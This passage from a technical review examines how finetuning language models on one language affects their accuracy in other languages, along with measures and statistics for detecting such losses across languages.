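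The German run also beat the English run in all ten languages, including English. Dobler and colleagues found no such general advantage for non-English data. On the puzzles their models practised, training in English raised English scores more than training in any other language did. The results may differ because Dobler and colleagues' reward fixed the reasoning language. Huang and colleagues suggest that models trained on non-English problems benefited from reasoning in a different language from the question.

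### Losses on puzzles about English words

Dobler and colleagues also tested their models on 30 kinds of puzzle absent from training. Training in Swahili raised the nine models' average scores on these puzzles by at least six points in all 14 test languages, but the three post-trained Qwen3 models suffered a severe loss.

Nine of the new puzzles involve English text, such as sorting words or spelling them backwards, and the models got worse at them after training in Swahili or Telugu. These are the changes for Qwen3-4B under the English reward, in points:

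| Trained on | English | Chinese | Spanish | Japanese | Bengali | Telugu | Swahili | Mean of 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | +2.2 | +3.1 | +4.0 | +4.8 | +5.5 | +7.8 | +6.8 | +4.9 |
| Bengali | −5.4 | +6.2 | −5.1 | +4.7 | +11.1 | +7.9 | +7.0 | +4.5 |
| Telugu | −13.6 | −10.9 | −11.8 | −0.5 | +5.6 | +7.6 | +5.1 | −3.5 |
| Swahili | −19.2 | −14.8 | −14.3 | −14.0 | +0.8 | +3.6 | +6.6 | −8.5 |
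| All eleven | +4.5 | +6.1 | +3.9 | +5.1 | +6.9 | +8.1 | +2.6 | +5.7 |

Here, training in a lower-resource language hurt performance in higher-resource ones. After Swahili training, scores fell in 11 of the 14 languages and rose only in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili. The same model gained 22.0 points in Swahili and 3.5 in English on the practised puzzles, so a developer who tested it only on those puzzles would have missed the losses.

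The test has 225 questions per language, with eight attempts at each, so a fall of 19 points is far too large to be explained by chance in the choice of questions. The paper reports this effect only for Swahili and Telugu, but Bengali training also lowered Qwen3-4B's scores in English and Spanish by about five points, though a drop of that size is less certain to be real.

The model may have picked up a way of responding that works badly with prompts in English or Spanish. It probably did not forget the English words themselves, since it improved on the same kinds of puzzle when the prompt was in Swahili. This evidence is weak, though, because Swahili scores had less room to fall and more room to rise. Across all 30 new kinds of puzzle, Qwen3-4B started at 44.1% in English and 17.5% in Swahili.

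### Hard mathematics without English prompts

The losses in mathematics were larger and followed training in many more languages. PolyMath is a maths test in 18 languages with four levels of difficulty. The lowest level is about as hard as MGSM, and Dobler and colleagues group the other three as hard mathematics. The table gives the average change over all 18 languages, in points, again under the English reward:

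| Trained on | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B | SmolLM3-3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | −2.4 | −4.2 | −3.9 | −0.5 |
| Spanish | −7.2 | −19.2 | −8.6 | −0.8 |
| German | −13.4 | −22.6 | −12.7 | −0.1 |
| Russian | −13.4 | −27.9 | −17.4 | −0.5 |
| Telugu | −23.0 | −18.5 | −28.5 | −0.7 |
| Swahili | −16.2 | −25.5 | −25.7 | −5.0 |
| All eleven | −12.8 | −22.4 | −8.9 | −0.6 |

Qwen3-4B started at about 38%, so a loss of 20 points cut its score by more than half. In all the harmful runs, few or none of the prompts were in English. The mixture of all eleven languages contained about 2,900 English problems out of 32,000, too few to prevent a loss in Qwen3-4B. Training in a lower-resource language is not the only cause, because Russian did more damage to this model than Swahili or Telugu.

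Scores usually fell most in English. After training in Swahili, Qwen3-4B's score on hard mathematics fell by 37.8 points in English and 14.8 in Swahili. On the easier MGSM problems, its English score fell by only 0.2 points and its average over all languages rose by 1.5, so a developer who tested only on MGSM would have missed the loss on hard mathematics.

The three Qwen3 models without post-training showed none of this damage. Their hard-mathematics scores rose on average, both in the training language and in others, and Qwen3-4B-Base gained 12.6 points even from training in Swahili. Their scores had started very low and could not fall much further. The lack of post-training also explains much of the apparent conflict with Huang and colleagues, who found non-English training harmless and even preferable. Both of their starting models lacked post-training, and Dobler and colleagues also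 found broad gains in such models.

### Possible causes

Part of the drop may come from a cap on answer length. Dobler and colleagues limited every attempt to 16,384 tokens in both training and testing, and an attempt that reaches the cap before giving its final answer can't be marked correct. The same cap applied to every test, so it can explain a loss only if training changed the length of the model's reasoning.

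Training could have made the model's reasoning longer or shorter. It ignored attempts that ran past the cap, so the model was not penalised for them and may have started to overrun more often on hard problems. Or the model may have learned to reason more briefly, because only attempts that finished within the cap could earn a reward and the puzzles began at the lowest difficulty. Brief reasoning could be enough for grade-school maths but not for harder problems.

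The final scores fit the second possibility. In languages other than the training language, the finetuned Qwen3-4B averaged 18.1% on hard mathematics, close to the 17.4% of Qwen3-4B-Base after the same training. The 8-billion-parameter models averaged 21.5% and 21.2%. Finetuning may therefore have undone much of the long reasoning that post-training had added. The smallest pair of models fits this explanation less well, at 12.4% and 7.4%.

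However, the cap can't be the whole explanation, because English training used the same cap and lowered these models' scores by only two to four points. The language of the prompts must also matter, perhaps by changing how long the model reasons. The analysis of the losses does not examine answer length. Retesting the models with a higher cap, and counting how many answers were cut off before and after training, would show how much of the loss is due to truncation.

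Dobler and colleagues also left out a common safeguard, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, as several recent large training runs have done. Many versions of GRPO subtract this penalty, β × D, where D is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the model's output probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the penalty's strength. Huang and colleagues used it with β = 0.001, and Gupta and colleagues also include a KL penalty. Dobler and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty might have reduced both the losses and the gains.

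It is unclear how much the penalty would have helped. Training normally computes it on the model's attempts at the training problems, so in a Swahili run it would directly limit changes in how the model answers Swahili puzzles, but only indirectly limit changes on English mathematics. Huang and colleagues saw no losses in their experiments, but their starting models had less to lose, so this result does not show that the penalty works.

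Every run used a single random seed. In the Greek finetunes described earlier, changing only the seed moved a reasoning score by as much as 7.7 points, so the order of the harmful languages in the table may be partly due to chance. Chance is less likely to explain why English training caused the smallest loss in all three post-trained Qwen3 models. If all eleven languages were equally harmful, that would happen about once in 1,300 times. But the three models come from one family, and SmolLM3 showed much smaller losses, so the pattern may depend on something in Qwen's post-training.

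All nine models also used the same learning rate and 500 training steps, which may have been too much training for models that could already reason well. On easy mathematics, Qwen3-4B gained about one point in the training language, while Qwen3-4B-Base gained 61. Stopping earlier might have kept most of the benefit to the post-trained models and avoided some of the harm. Dobler and colleagues accept that tuning each combination separately could reduce the losses.

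### The cost of rewarding native reasoning

All the losses above occurred when models were rewarded for reasoning in English. Rewarding reasoning in the user's language, which matters for serving users, usually lowers accuracy further. In the training languages, models rewarded for English reasoning scored 1.3 to 4.1 points higher than those rewarded for reasoning in the user's language, depending on the model. The gap was larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili, whose speakers were already the worst served, than in French, Chinese, Japanese or German.

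This comparison covers only runs in which both rewards controlled the reasoning language. Including the eight unsuccessful pairs reduces the average drop from 2.8 points to 2.4. Earlier work found larger drops. According to Dobler and colleagues, Huang and colleagues found drops of up to 10 points when they rewarded reasoning in Chinese or German, but they also used prompts that forced the language.

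Pretrained models usually improve less than they could have, rather than getting worse. Averaged over all the test languages, Qwen3-4B-Base trained on Telugu problems gained 5.8 points on hard mathematics with the native reward and 14.8 with the English reward. Models trained with the native reward in one language often reasoned in that language even when the question was in another, which may partly explain the English reward's advantage in languages outside the training data.

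Some post-trained models lost accuracy with the native reward but gained with the English one. When SmolLM3-3B trained on Chinese, its average on hard mathematics fell by 6.1 points with the native reward and rose by 1.1 with the English reward. Chinese itself still gained 2.0 points with the native reward, so the losses were in other languages. A higher average can also hide a large loss in one language. Training the smallest Gemma model on Thai with the native reward raised its average on easy mathematics by 2.4 points across languages but lowered its English score by 16.2.

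Reinforcement learning can lower a model's score even in the language that the reward favours. When the larger Gemma model, with 4 billion parameters, was trained on Bengali problems with a reward for reasoning in Bengali, its combined average Bengali score on the unpractised puzzles and the mathematics tests fell by 3.0 points. Training with the English reward raised that score by 9.4 points. The same model had no such overall loss after Swahili training with the native reward, and neither did the smaller Gemma model after Bengali training. Each combination was run only once, so it is unclear whether Bengali is a particular problem for the larger model or whether that run simply went badly.

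## Correct answers that do not reach users in their own language

Rewarding a model for reasoning in the user's language usually costs some accuracy, as the experiments above show. A test that counts only correct final answers captures this cost but not the benefit, because an Arabic question with a correct answer earns full marks even if all the working is in English. *What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?*, by Hongyang Li and colleagues, uses a stricter measure called delivery:

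J = C ∧ L ∧ T

A response counts as delivered (J) if its final answer is correct (C), its visible reasoning is in the requested language (L), and it finishes (T). The symbol ∧ means "and".

Li and colleagues tested Qwen3 models on 70 competition maths problems, with 16 attempts at each problem in each language. The prompts were entirely in the language being tested and asked the model to reason in that language. A program divided the reasoning into short segments and sampled some of them. The reasoning counted as being in the requested language (L) if at least half of the sampled segments were. An attempt counted as unfinished if it reached the limit of 24,576 tokens, or if it was so repetitive that file compression could shrink it by more than 85%.

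### Why the three rates cannot be multiplied

Li and colleagues check whether each response is in the requested language, correct and finished, because the separate rates don't show how often all three conditions hold together. Suppose a model gives ten responses, all in the requested language, of which six are correct and eight finish. Multiplying the rates gives 100% × 60% × 80% = 48%. But if both unfinished responses are among the four wrong ones, all six correct responses meet all three conditions, and the true rate is 60%.

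After Qwen3-4B went through SFT on six languages, 61.4% of its responses were correct, 99.4% were in the requested language and 78.9% finished, on average over the five languages other than English. Multiplying these rates gives 48.2%, but a direct count showed that 60.2% of responses met all three conditions. The three rates alone allow any result from 39.7% to 61.4%. The actual figure was near the top of that range because responses that failed to finish were nearly always wrong as well.

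### Qwen3-4B from release to reinforcement learning

These are the averages for Chinese, Spanish, French, Arabic and Russian at each stage of training:

| Stage | Correct | In the requested language | Unfinished | Delivered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 76.2% | 39.8% | 4.7% | 28.6% |
| After multilingual SFT | 61.4% | 99.4% | 21.1% | 60.2% |
| Then reinforcement learning for correctness alone | 60.5% | 8.7% | 0.3% | 5.0% |
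| Or reinforcement learning that also rewards language | 60.1% | 99.8% | 0.5% | 60.0% |

The released model solved most of the problems but reasoned in English for nearly all Spanish, French and Arabic prompts, so poor delivery was not confined to lower-resource languages. Its delivery rate of 28.6% came almost entirely from Chinese and Russian, where it used the requested language more than 99% of the time. The larger Qwen3-8B used Russian in only 34.6% of its responses to Russian prompts. In Swedish, Qwen3-8B solved 94.3% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts, but never while reasoning in Swedish.

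Explicitly asking the model to reason in another language did not help when the problem was in English. In a separate test with 30 English problems, when asked to reason in a given language, the released Qwen3-4B never did so in Chinese, Spanish, French or Arabic, and did so in Russian only 4.2% of the time.

For the SFT stage, Li and colleagues trained all the model's weights on about 43,000 worked solutions, split roughly equally among English and the five other languages. Another Qwen model had translated most of them from English. Delivery rose by 64.5 points in both Spanish and French and by 53.6 in Arabic, but it fell by 16.5 points in Chinese and 7.9 in Russian. The model already reasoned in Chinese and Russian, so speakers of those languages got less accurate answers with no gain in readability.

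### Loops and lost accuracy after SFT

After SFT, the share of unfinished responses rose from 4.7% to 21.1% in the five non-English languages and fell from 6.8% to 3.2% in English. Nearly all of the increase came from loops, in which the model repeats itself. Looping rose by 25.9 percentage points in Arabic, about 17 in Chinese and Russian, 8.8 in French and 6.2 in Spanish. One Arabic attempt at a problem about sharing orange juice among four glasses repeated the same sentence 442 times before reaching the token limit. A French attempt at that problem repeated a sentence 25 times but then gave the right answer, so some responses that count as unfinished are still usable.

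The compression test may also exaggerate the increase in Arabic. Computers usually store each Arabic letter as two bytes, the first of which varies little, so Arabic text compresses more easily than the English reasoning it replaced. This can't explain the increases in Chinese and Russian, because the model reasoned in those languages both before and after SFT.

The loops depended partly on which language the model reasoned in. Li and colleagues also finetuned the released model on 9,800 solutions in English alone. Looping rose by 8.0 points in Chinese and 14.9 in Russian, but by less than one point in Spanish, French and Arabic, where the model continued to reason in English. English-only finetuning can therefore make a model less reliable in the languages it already reasons in, while appearing harmless in the others.

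The same comparison shows that most of the lost accuracy did not come from mixing languages. English accuracy fell by about as much after English-only SFT as after multilingual SFT, and ended in the same range when Li and colleagues trained on only one of the other five languages. Across those five languages, correctness fell by an average of 12.6 points after English-only SFT and 14.8 after multilingual SFT.

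Arabic is an exception, falling 10.7 points after English-only SFT and 22.1 after multilingual SFT. Looping is a likely reason, since a response stuck in a loop seldom reaches an answer. The Arabic training data was also the poorest. In a sample of its solutions, 16% still contained a substantial amount of English, compared with 4% to 6% in the other translated languages.

Li and colleagues suggest that SFT overwrote some of the model's earlier training in maths. Errors in the data are probably not the whole explanation. About 18.5% of the original solutions had a wrong final answer, but Qwen3-8B lost 12.1 points even though they had filtered its data for correctness. There is fairly good evidence that SFT generally lowers scores, though the English-only and single-language runs used less data and smaller batches than the multilingual one, and each run used only one random seed.

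### Three rewards

Li and colleagues then applied reinforcement learning to the multilingual SFT model, using about 16,750 maths problems spread over the six languages. Their algorithm, PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization), resembles GRPO but compares each reward with a second network's estimate of the expected reward instead of a group average. They used three rewards:

R(correctness) = C

R(additive) = 0.7C + 0.3ℓ

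R(gated) = C × (0.7 + 0.3ℓ)

Here C is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and ℓ is a score from 0 to 1 for how far the response is in the requested language. For a Spanish problem, the rewards are:

| Response | Correctness | Additive | Gated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, reasoning in Spanish | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct, reasoning in English | 1 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Wrong, reasoning in Spanish | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |
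| Wrong, reasoning in English | 0 | 0 | 0 |

(All three runs also had the same penalty for overlong responses.)

The correctness reward is the same for English and Spanish reasoning, so training favours whichever language succeeds more often. Suppose the model reasons in English on half of its attempts at Spanish problems and in Spanish on the other half, and 60% of the English attempts are right but 40% of the Spanish ones. The average reward is 0.5, so English attempts score 0.1 above it on average and Spanish attempts 0.1 below. English attempts become more common, and the model gets less practice reasoning in Spanish.

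*When Verifiable Rewards Switch the Language* (2025) describes the same drift in other models. Training Llama 3.2 3B on Ukrainian maths problems with a correctness reward raised its accuracy from 53.8% to 70.9%, but the share of Ukrainian words in its responses fell from 82.9% to 0.3%. Harder problems made the drift more likely. A small Qwen model trained on easy Korean problems kept reasoning in Korean, but when the training data also included harder problems, it switched mostly to English.

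In Li and colleagues' experiment, however, returning to English barely improved accuracy. The final models scored 60.5% when trained with the correctness reward and 60.1% when trained with the rewards that included language. English may have helped only early in training, when attempts in other languages often looped.

The additive reward keeps the model in the requested language but gives 0.3 for a wrong answer in fluent Spanish. In the training steps that Li and colleagues recorded, wrong answers generally accounted for 44% to 82% of the total reward. After 200 steps, they switched to the gated reward, which, like Dobler and colleagues' reward, gives credit for language only when the answer is correct. The resulting model gave nearly all its correct answers in the requested language.

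The experiment shows that a language term in the reward matters, but it is less clear that gating does. The model delivered a solution to 83.4% of the problems at least once in 16 attempts before the switch to the gated reward, and to 81.7% at the end. Accuracy on a set of problems monitored during training rose from 5.0% to 17.2% under the gated reward, but that phase also had a shorter response limit and larger batches, and there was no equally long run with the additive reward for comparison.

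Reinforcement learning stopped the loops, but the model did not solve more problems. Most of the previously unfinished responses were now finished but wrong, and the share of responses that were wrong but in the requested language rose from 18% to 39%. Li and colleagues point out that a short wrong answer wastes fewer tokens than a loop and is easier to check, but may mislead a user more than an obvious failure.

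The whole sequence of training helped some languages and probably harmed others. These are the percentages of problems with at least one delivered solution in 16 attempts:

| Language | As released | After multilingual SFT | After the gated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 92.9 | 94.3 | 85.7 |
| Chinese | 91.4 | 85.7 | 81.4 |
| Russian | 85.7 | 82.9 | 80.0 |
| Spanish | 1.4 | 87.1 | 80.0 |
| French | 0.0 | 87.1 | 87.1 |
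| Arabic | 0.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 |

The declines in English, Chinese and Russian are uncertain because each amounts to only four to seven problems, at 1.4 points per problem. The gains in the other three languages are far too large to be due to chance.

### Answers in the wrong language

In these experiments, L depends on the reasoning and not on the final answer, which in competition maths is usually just a number. For most other questions, the language of the answer matters more. Rahmati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *CoCo-CoLa*, finetuned Llama 3 models on factual questions in one language at a time. They then tested each model on questions whose correct answers differ between English and the language of the question. They counted correct answers in either language and calculated

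CoCo-CoLa ratio = correct answers in the question's language / correct answers in that language or English

Multiplying the share of correct answers by this ratio gives the share that are both correct and in the right language. Multiplication is valid here because the ratio already refers only to correct answers. These are the results for Llama 3.2 3B, in percent:

| Question language | Correct in either language, before | Correct in either, after English SFT | Correct in the right language, before | Correct in the right language, after English SFT | Correct in the right language, after SFT in that language |
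|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 20.6 | 62.6 | 10.8 | 9.2 | 47.4 |
| German | 17.0 | 49.3 | 9.6 | 9.7 | 50.9 |
| Spanish | 19.2 | 57.6 | 11.8 | 9.1 | 53.8 |
| Hindi | 15.8 | 38.3 | 5.0 | 3.8 | 30.7 |

English finetuning more than doubled the share of questions the model got right in every language, but users who read no English would have seen no benefit. In French, Spanish and Hindi, they would have received slightly fewer usable answers than before, even though a test that accepts answers in either English or the user's language would show a large gain. Finetuning in the user's own language instead gave 27 to 45 points more usable answers.

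Most of this damage seems to come from a learned habit rather than lost knowledge. When Rahmati and colleagues trained only the later layers of the English-finetuned model on the user's language, its accuracy in that language came close to that of a model fully finetuned in it. They classify none of the languages they tested as lower-resource, so this method might work less well in Swahili or Yoruba.

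A model may also answer in a different language when problems get harder. Shafique and Marchisio (2026), in *Hidden Language Consistency Phenomena in Reasoning LLMs*, measured the languages of the reasoning and the answer separately on PolyMath. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 98.1% of the easiest Bengali problems in Bengali, but only 0.5% of those at the next level of difficulty. Yet its accuracy rose from 47.5% to 50.9%. On Swahili problems, accuracy rose from 4.5% to 35.7% while the share of answers in Swahili fell from 85.3% to 1.6%, so at most 1.6% of answers at the harder level were both correct and in Swahili.

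These results come from released models, so they don't show which stage of training caused the switch. But a model can reason in English and still answer in another language. Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking never reasoned in Arabic, yet even on the hardest problems it gave at least 90% of its answers in the requested language for each of the eight languages tested. Three models without a separate reasoning stage also showed no sudden switch in answer language.

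*Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (Skorobogat, Prabhu and Bethge, 2026) reports a similar difference between two Qwen3 models on translated competition maths. Qwen3-32B answered Swahili prompts in Swahili only about half the time. The much larger Qwen3-235B-Thinking always answered in the language of the prompt, though it reasoned mostly in English. On questions about regional knowledge, it both reasoned and answered in the language of the prompt.

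Wrong-language answers were uncommon in the leading commercial models of 2025. *Language Confusion Gate* checked for Latin, Chinese or Japanese characters in text that should have contained none. Latin characters appeared by mistake in 0.67% of responses from GPT-5-Chat and 0.35% from Claude Sonnet 4, compared with 5.07% from the open-weight Qwen3-235B-Instruct. Developers can train models directly to avoid this problem. *Think Natively* (2025) describes a reward that requires the question, reasoning and answer to be in the same language.

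### Whether English reasoning harms the user

The delivery measure gives no credit for a correct answer in Spanish if the reasoning before it is in English. Whether a Spanish speaker loses anything in that case depends on what they want the response for.

Users who only want to read the answer lose little or nothing when the model reasons in another language. The released Qwen3-4B would serve them better than the final model, because 76.2% of its answers were correct, compared with 60.1% of the final model's. Many products hide the raw reasoning or show only a summary, so the language of the reasoning doesn't directly affect their users. A better measure for these users would be whether the answer is correct, finished and in their language.

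Users can check a model's reasoning only if they can read it. A doctor, for example, might want to see whether a model has misread a patient's symptoms. *HealMed* (2026) reports that a medical model, HuatuoGPT-o1-72B, reasoned mostly in Japanese on Japanese questions but mostly in English on Thai ones, though the Thai result comes from only seven responses. A Thai doctor who doesn't read English could not check the English reasoning.

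It is uncertain how much this matters, because reasoning can be hard to check even in one's own language. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) considers it very likely that users prefer to inspect reasoning in the language of their question, but this is an assumption of the experiment, not a finding. Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025), in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, asked 100 people to rate on a five-point scale how well they understood reasoning about English questions. Raw reasoning from DeepSeek R1 scored 3.46, and summaries of it scored 4.55. Participants also found the raw reasoning much more tiring to read. Felder (2025), in *ReTrace*, found that people understood a model's reasoning more accurately from interactive diagrams than from the raw text.

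Reasoning that users can read may still be invalid. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (2026), models trained on artificial maths problems with valid solutions gave invalid reasoning for 31.6% of their correct answers to the hardest problems. Users who get the reasoning in their own language can check it and might notice such an error, but checking is not reliable, because the error might also lead them to reject a correct answer.

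The loss is clearest for someone who wants to learn. A student who asks how to share orange juice equally among four glasses needs the method, and a correct number after a page of English is of little use if they can't read English. None of these experiments measured what people learn from a model's reasoning, so the size of the loss is unknown. A model could also reason in English and then write a clear solution in Spanish. That would probably teach the student more than raw Spanish reasoning, but Li and colleagues' measure would still count the response as undelivered.

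## Evaluation that reveals or hides losses

A test may count the right kind of answer and still hide a loss, because developers usually condense the results for all languages into one or two figures. The invented five-language example from the first section shows how. Finetune A has the higher mean but costs Yoruba four points, while finetune B improves every language. These are the common summaries of those scores:

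| Summary | Starting model | Finetune A | Finetune B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 61.2 | 65.2 | 65.0 |
| Standard deviation | 15.5 | 20.6 | 16.0 |
| Standard deviation divided by mean | 0.253 | 0.316 | 0.247 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.141 | 0.177 | 0.138 |
| Lowest score | 40 | 36 | 41 |
| Worst change in any language | – | −4 | +1 |

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically lie from their mean. B improves every language but raises the standard deviation, because Yoruba gains one point while the others gain four or six. A developer who tried to minimise it would therefore keep the starting model, which is worse than B in every language. A model that scored 40 in all five languages would have a standard deviation of zero, even though English speakers would get half as many correct answers as before and nobody would get more.

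Dividing the standard deviation by the mean gives the coefficient of variation. It falls slightly under B because the mean grew by 6% and the standard deviation by less than 4%. Khanuja, Ruder and Talukdar (2022), in *Evaluating the Diversity, Equity and Inclusion of NLP Technology*, prefer the Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure inequality of income:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × mean)

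where xᵢ and xⱼ are the scores in two languages and n is the number of languages. For the starting model, the differences between the ten pairs of languages add up to 216. The double sum counts each pair twice, so G = 432 / (2 × 25 × 61.2) = 0.141. The coefficient is 0 when all languages score the same and approaches 1 when one language out of many has all the correct answers.

Khanuja and colleagues reject the standard deviation because it depends on the scale of the scores, has no upper limit and is sensitive to outliers. The Gini coefficient falls when every language gains the same number of points, and it stays the same when every score changes in the same proportion. That is a drawback for detecting losses, because a finetune that halved every score would leave it unchanged.

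Both ratios also depend on whether they are calculated from correct answers or errors. The error rates under B are 16%, 20%, 34%, 46% and 59%. Their standard deviation is the same as for accuracy, 16.0, but their mean is only 35.0, so the coefficient of variation is 0.458, up from 0.399 for the starting model. The Gini coefficient of the errors also rises, from 0.223 to 0.256. It is therefore accurate to say both that B made correct answers slightly more equal across languages and that it made errors less equal. Errors fell by a fifth in English but barely changed in Yoruba.

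Most of these summaries also do not depend on which language has which score. If Hindi fell from 62 to 40 and Yoruba rose from 40 to 62, only the worst change, −22, would reveal the swap. The lowest score does not reflect a loss in a language that still scores above the lowest one. If finetuning left Yoruba at 40, Hindi could fall from 62 to 41 without changing the lowest score. The worst change covers only one language and does not measure missed gains.

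Another kind of summary weights languages by their speakers. Khanuja and colleagues use a measure from earlier work by Blasi and colleagues, in which each language gets the weight

d(L) = n(L)^τ / Σ n(K)^τ

where n(L) is its number of speakers, the sum runs over all the languages K, and τ is a number from 0 to 1. With τ = 0, all languages count equally. With τ = 1, they count in proportion to their speakers. India has 691.6 million speakers of Hindi and 23.6 million of Assamese by their figures, so at τ = 1 a gain of one point in Hindi cancels out a loss of 29 points in Assamese. At τ = 0.5, it cancels out a loss of about five. The weighted score is useful for estimating total benefit, but it can hide a loss in a small language more thoroughly than the plain mean does.

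### Separating hard tests from badly served languages

Averages mislead in another way when languages appear in different tests. A language that appears only in an easy test will seem well served. The "performance potential" of Hu and colleagues, the score that an average model would reach, is meant to correct for this. They begin by splitting each published score into parts:

s = μ + α(L) + β(t) + u(m) + ε

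Here μ is a common starting value, α(L) is the effect of the language, β(t) the effect of the test, u(m) the effect of the model, and ε whatever is left over. They fitted this equation to 1,364 published results, covering 13 models or model variants and 11 datasets. The measure then takes three steps:

1. Estimate the potential for each language and test, P(L, t) = μ + α(L) + β(t). The model's effect drops out because it averages zero over all models.
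2. Divide a model's actual score by the potential to get its realisation ratio, s / P(L, t). A ratio above 1 means that the model does better than an average model would.
3. Take the standard deviation of a model's ratios over all its languages and tests, and divide it by their mean. A low result means that the model comes about equally close to the potential everywhere.

Averaging each language's potential over all tests also gives a ranking of languages. Haitian Creole appears in only one of the datasets, a common-sense test called XCOPA on which models do well. Its average published score of 73.0 ranked it 10th of 53 languages, but its estimated potential of 58.5 ranked it 34th. Bengali rose from 43rd to 32nd because it had appeared in harder tests.

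The models in the study are now of mainly historical interest, but their results show that strength and evenness can come apart:

| Model | Mean realisation ratio | Variation of the ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Multilingual BERT (mBERT), finetuned | 1.04 | 0.19 |
| GPT-4 | 1.07 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4, with the tests translated into English | 1.11 | 0.10 |
| XGLM | 0.73 | 0.10 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.68 | 0.46 |

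mBERT was a little more even than GPT-4 and a little weaker. XGLM was among the most even and also among the weakest. Translating the tests into English first made GPT-4 both stronger and more even, so the variation depends on how researchers use a model as well as on the model itself. The mBERT result also doesn't show that finetuning makes a model more even, because nobody compared the same model before and after.

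Two languages can have the same ratio of score to estimated potential even when their scores are far apart. English has an estimated potential of 77.7 and Wolof, a West African language, 22.9. A model that scored exactly those figures would have a ratio of 1 in both languages, and so no variation between them, even though Wolof trailed English by about 55 points. The measure compares models with one another, so it doesn't show a weakness they all share.

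The ratio of a model's score in a language to the score achievable in that language, P, could help measure how much of its achievable performance each language loses in finetuning. Finetuning doesn't change P, so when the score goes from S to F, the ratio changes by (F − S) / P. A loss of four points lowers the ratio by 0.05 in English and by 0.17 in Wolof, because the achievable score is lower in Wolof.

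The equation assumes that a language's effect is the same on every test, which is unlikely to be exactly true. Statistical checks also rejected two of its assumptions about the leftover term. Still, the rankings hardly changed when Hu and colleagues removed the ten most extreme results, and the language ranking agreed well with one based on a different benchmark (rank correlation of 0.87 over 50 languages). They used a simple equation partly because a more detailed one would need scores for each language and model, and many published evaluations give only averages over languages.

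### How much of a change is chance

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random sample of all the questions it might have contained. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(p(1 − p) / n)

and the 95% margin is 1.96 times that. At 80% accuracy on 250 questions, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 250) = 0.025, so the margin is about five points either way. If two models with scores near 80% took separate tests of this size, the margin for the difference between them would be about seven points.

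A developer who gives the same questions to the starting model and the finetuned one can do much better, because most questions are easy or hard for both. Only the questions whose result changed carry information about the difference. If g questions went from wrong to right and l went from right to wrong, then

change = (g − l) / n

standard error ≈ √(g + l − (g − l)² / n) / n

Suppose a model's Swahili score falls from 200 correct answers out of 250 to 190, a loss of four percentage points. Treating the two scores as independent gives −4 ± 7.3 points, which could easily be chance. A paired calculation compares the answers question by question. If 14 answers went from right to wrong and 4 from wrong to right, it gives −4 ± 3.3, which is fairly clear evidence of a loss. If 40 went from right to wrong and 30 from wrong to right, it gives −4 ± 6.5, and the loss is uncertain. The before and after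 scores are the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell which occurred unless the developer also publishes how many answers changed in each direction.

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Messing's finding that typical evaluation software reports standard errors 40% to 60% too small, and Wang's finding that paired analysis can be several times more powerful. For comparing a starting model with several finetunes at once, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) describes an extension of the paired test that first checks whether any of the models differ.

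*Donors and Recipients* counts every fall of at least one point as harm, so it can mistake chance for harm. If finetuning has no overall effect on a language but changes the result on 25 of 250 questions, with each change equally likely to go either way, the score will still fall by at least one point 34% of the time. With 1,000 questions and 100 changed results, it will do so 18% of the time. Repeating the experiment makes the average change more precise but doesn't remove these false alarms from the harm rate. Because the paper's overall harm rate is 7.1%, few of its results overall can be false alarms, but many of the falls behind the 21.5% rate on its shortened knowledge test may be.

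Testing more languages brings more false alarms. If finetuning has no effect on any of 20 languages, and each has a 2.5% chance of showing a significant loss by accident, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40%. This figure assumes independent results, so it changes somewhat for a parallel test set, where results are correlated across languages. The worst result may therefore look bad even when nothing is wrong. A developer can require stronger evidence of a loss in each language or retest the languages with the worst results on new questions.

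A language may have suffered a serious loss even if the measured loss was not statistically significant. A result of −4 ± 7.3, for example, is compatible with a loss of 11 points. To show that no serious loss occurred, a developer can use an equivalence test, with bounds fixed in advance as in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*. If the developer decides that a change of less than two points doesn't matter, the whole margin of error must lie within two points of zero. This takes about 960 questions per language if 10% of results change and the gains and losses exactly balance. With 250 questions, the margin would be 3.9 points, which is too wide to pass the test.

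Pooling languages adds less precision than the number of questions suggests. Ten translations of 250 maths problems make 2,500 questions, but a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German too. Miller recommends treating all translations of one problem as a cluster. For Anthropic models on MGSM, clustering raised the standard error of the average score from 0.86 points to 1.62, so the 2,500 questions gave about as much precision as 700 independent ones.

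Models may also answer the same question differently each time, and averaging over several attempts per question reduces this part of the noise. In Miller's example, where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 100% across questions, four attempts per question halve the variance (the square of the standard error), and further attempts can reduce it by at most two thirds in total. Miller advises against lowering the model's temperature, the setting that controls how random its answers are, because this makes answers more repeatable but can change the score itself.

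None of these calculations accounts for differences between training runs, which were large in the Greek finetunes described earlier. A small margin of error shows that one finetuned model got worse, but not that repeating the same recipe would produce another decline.

### Choosing a checkpoint by its average

Training programs save versions of the model, called checkpoints, during training, and developers often release the one with the best average score. Suppose A and B are checkpoints from the same run, with B saved earlier. On 250 questions in each of five languages, A's lead of 0.2 points in the mean amounts to two or three answers out of 1,250, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But choosing A over B would lower the scores for Swahili and Yoruba by five points each. Khanuja and colleagues warn that an increase in the average may come only from making the "rich richer".

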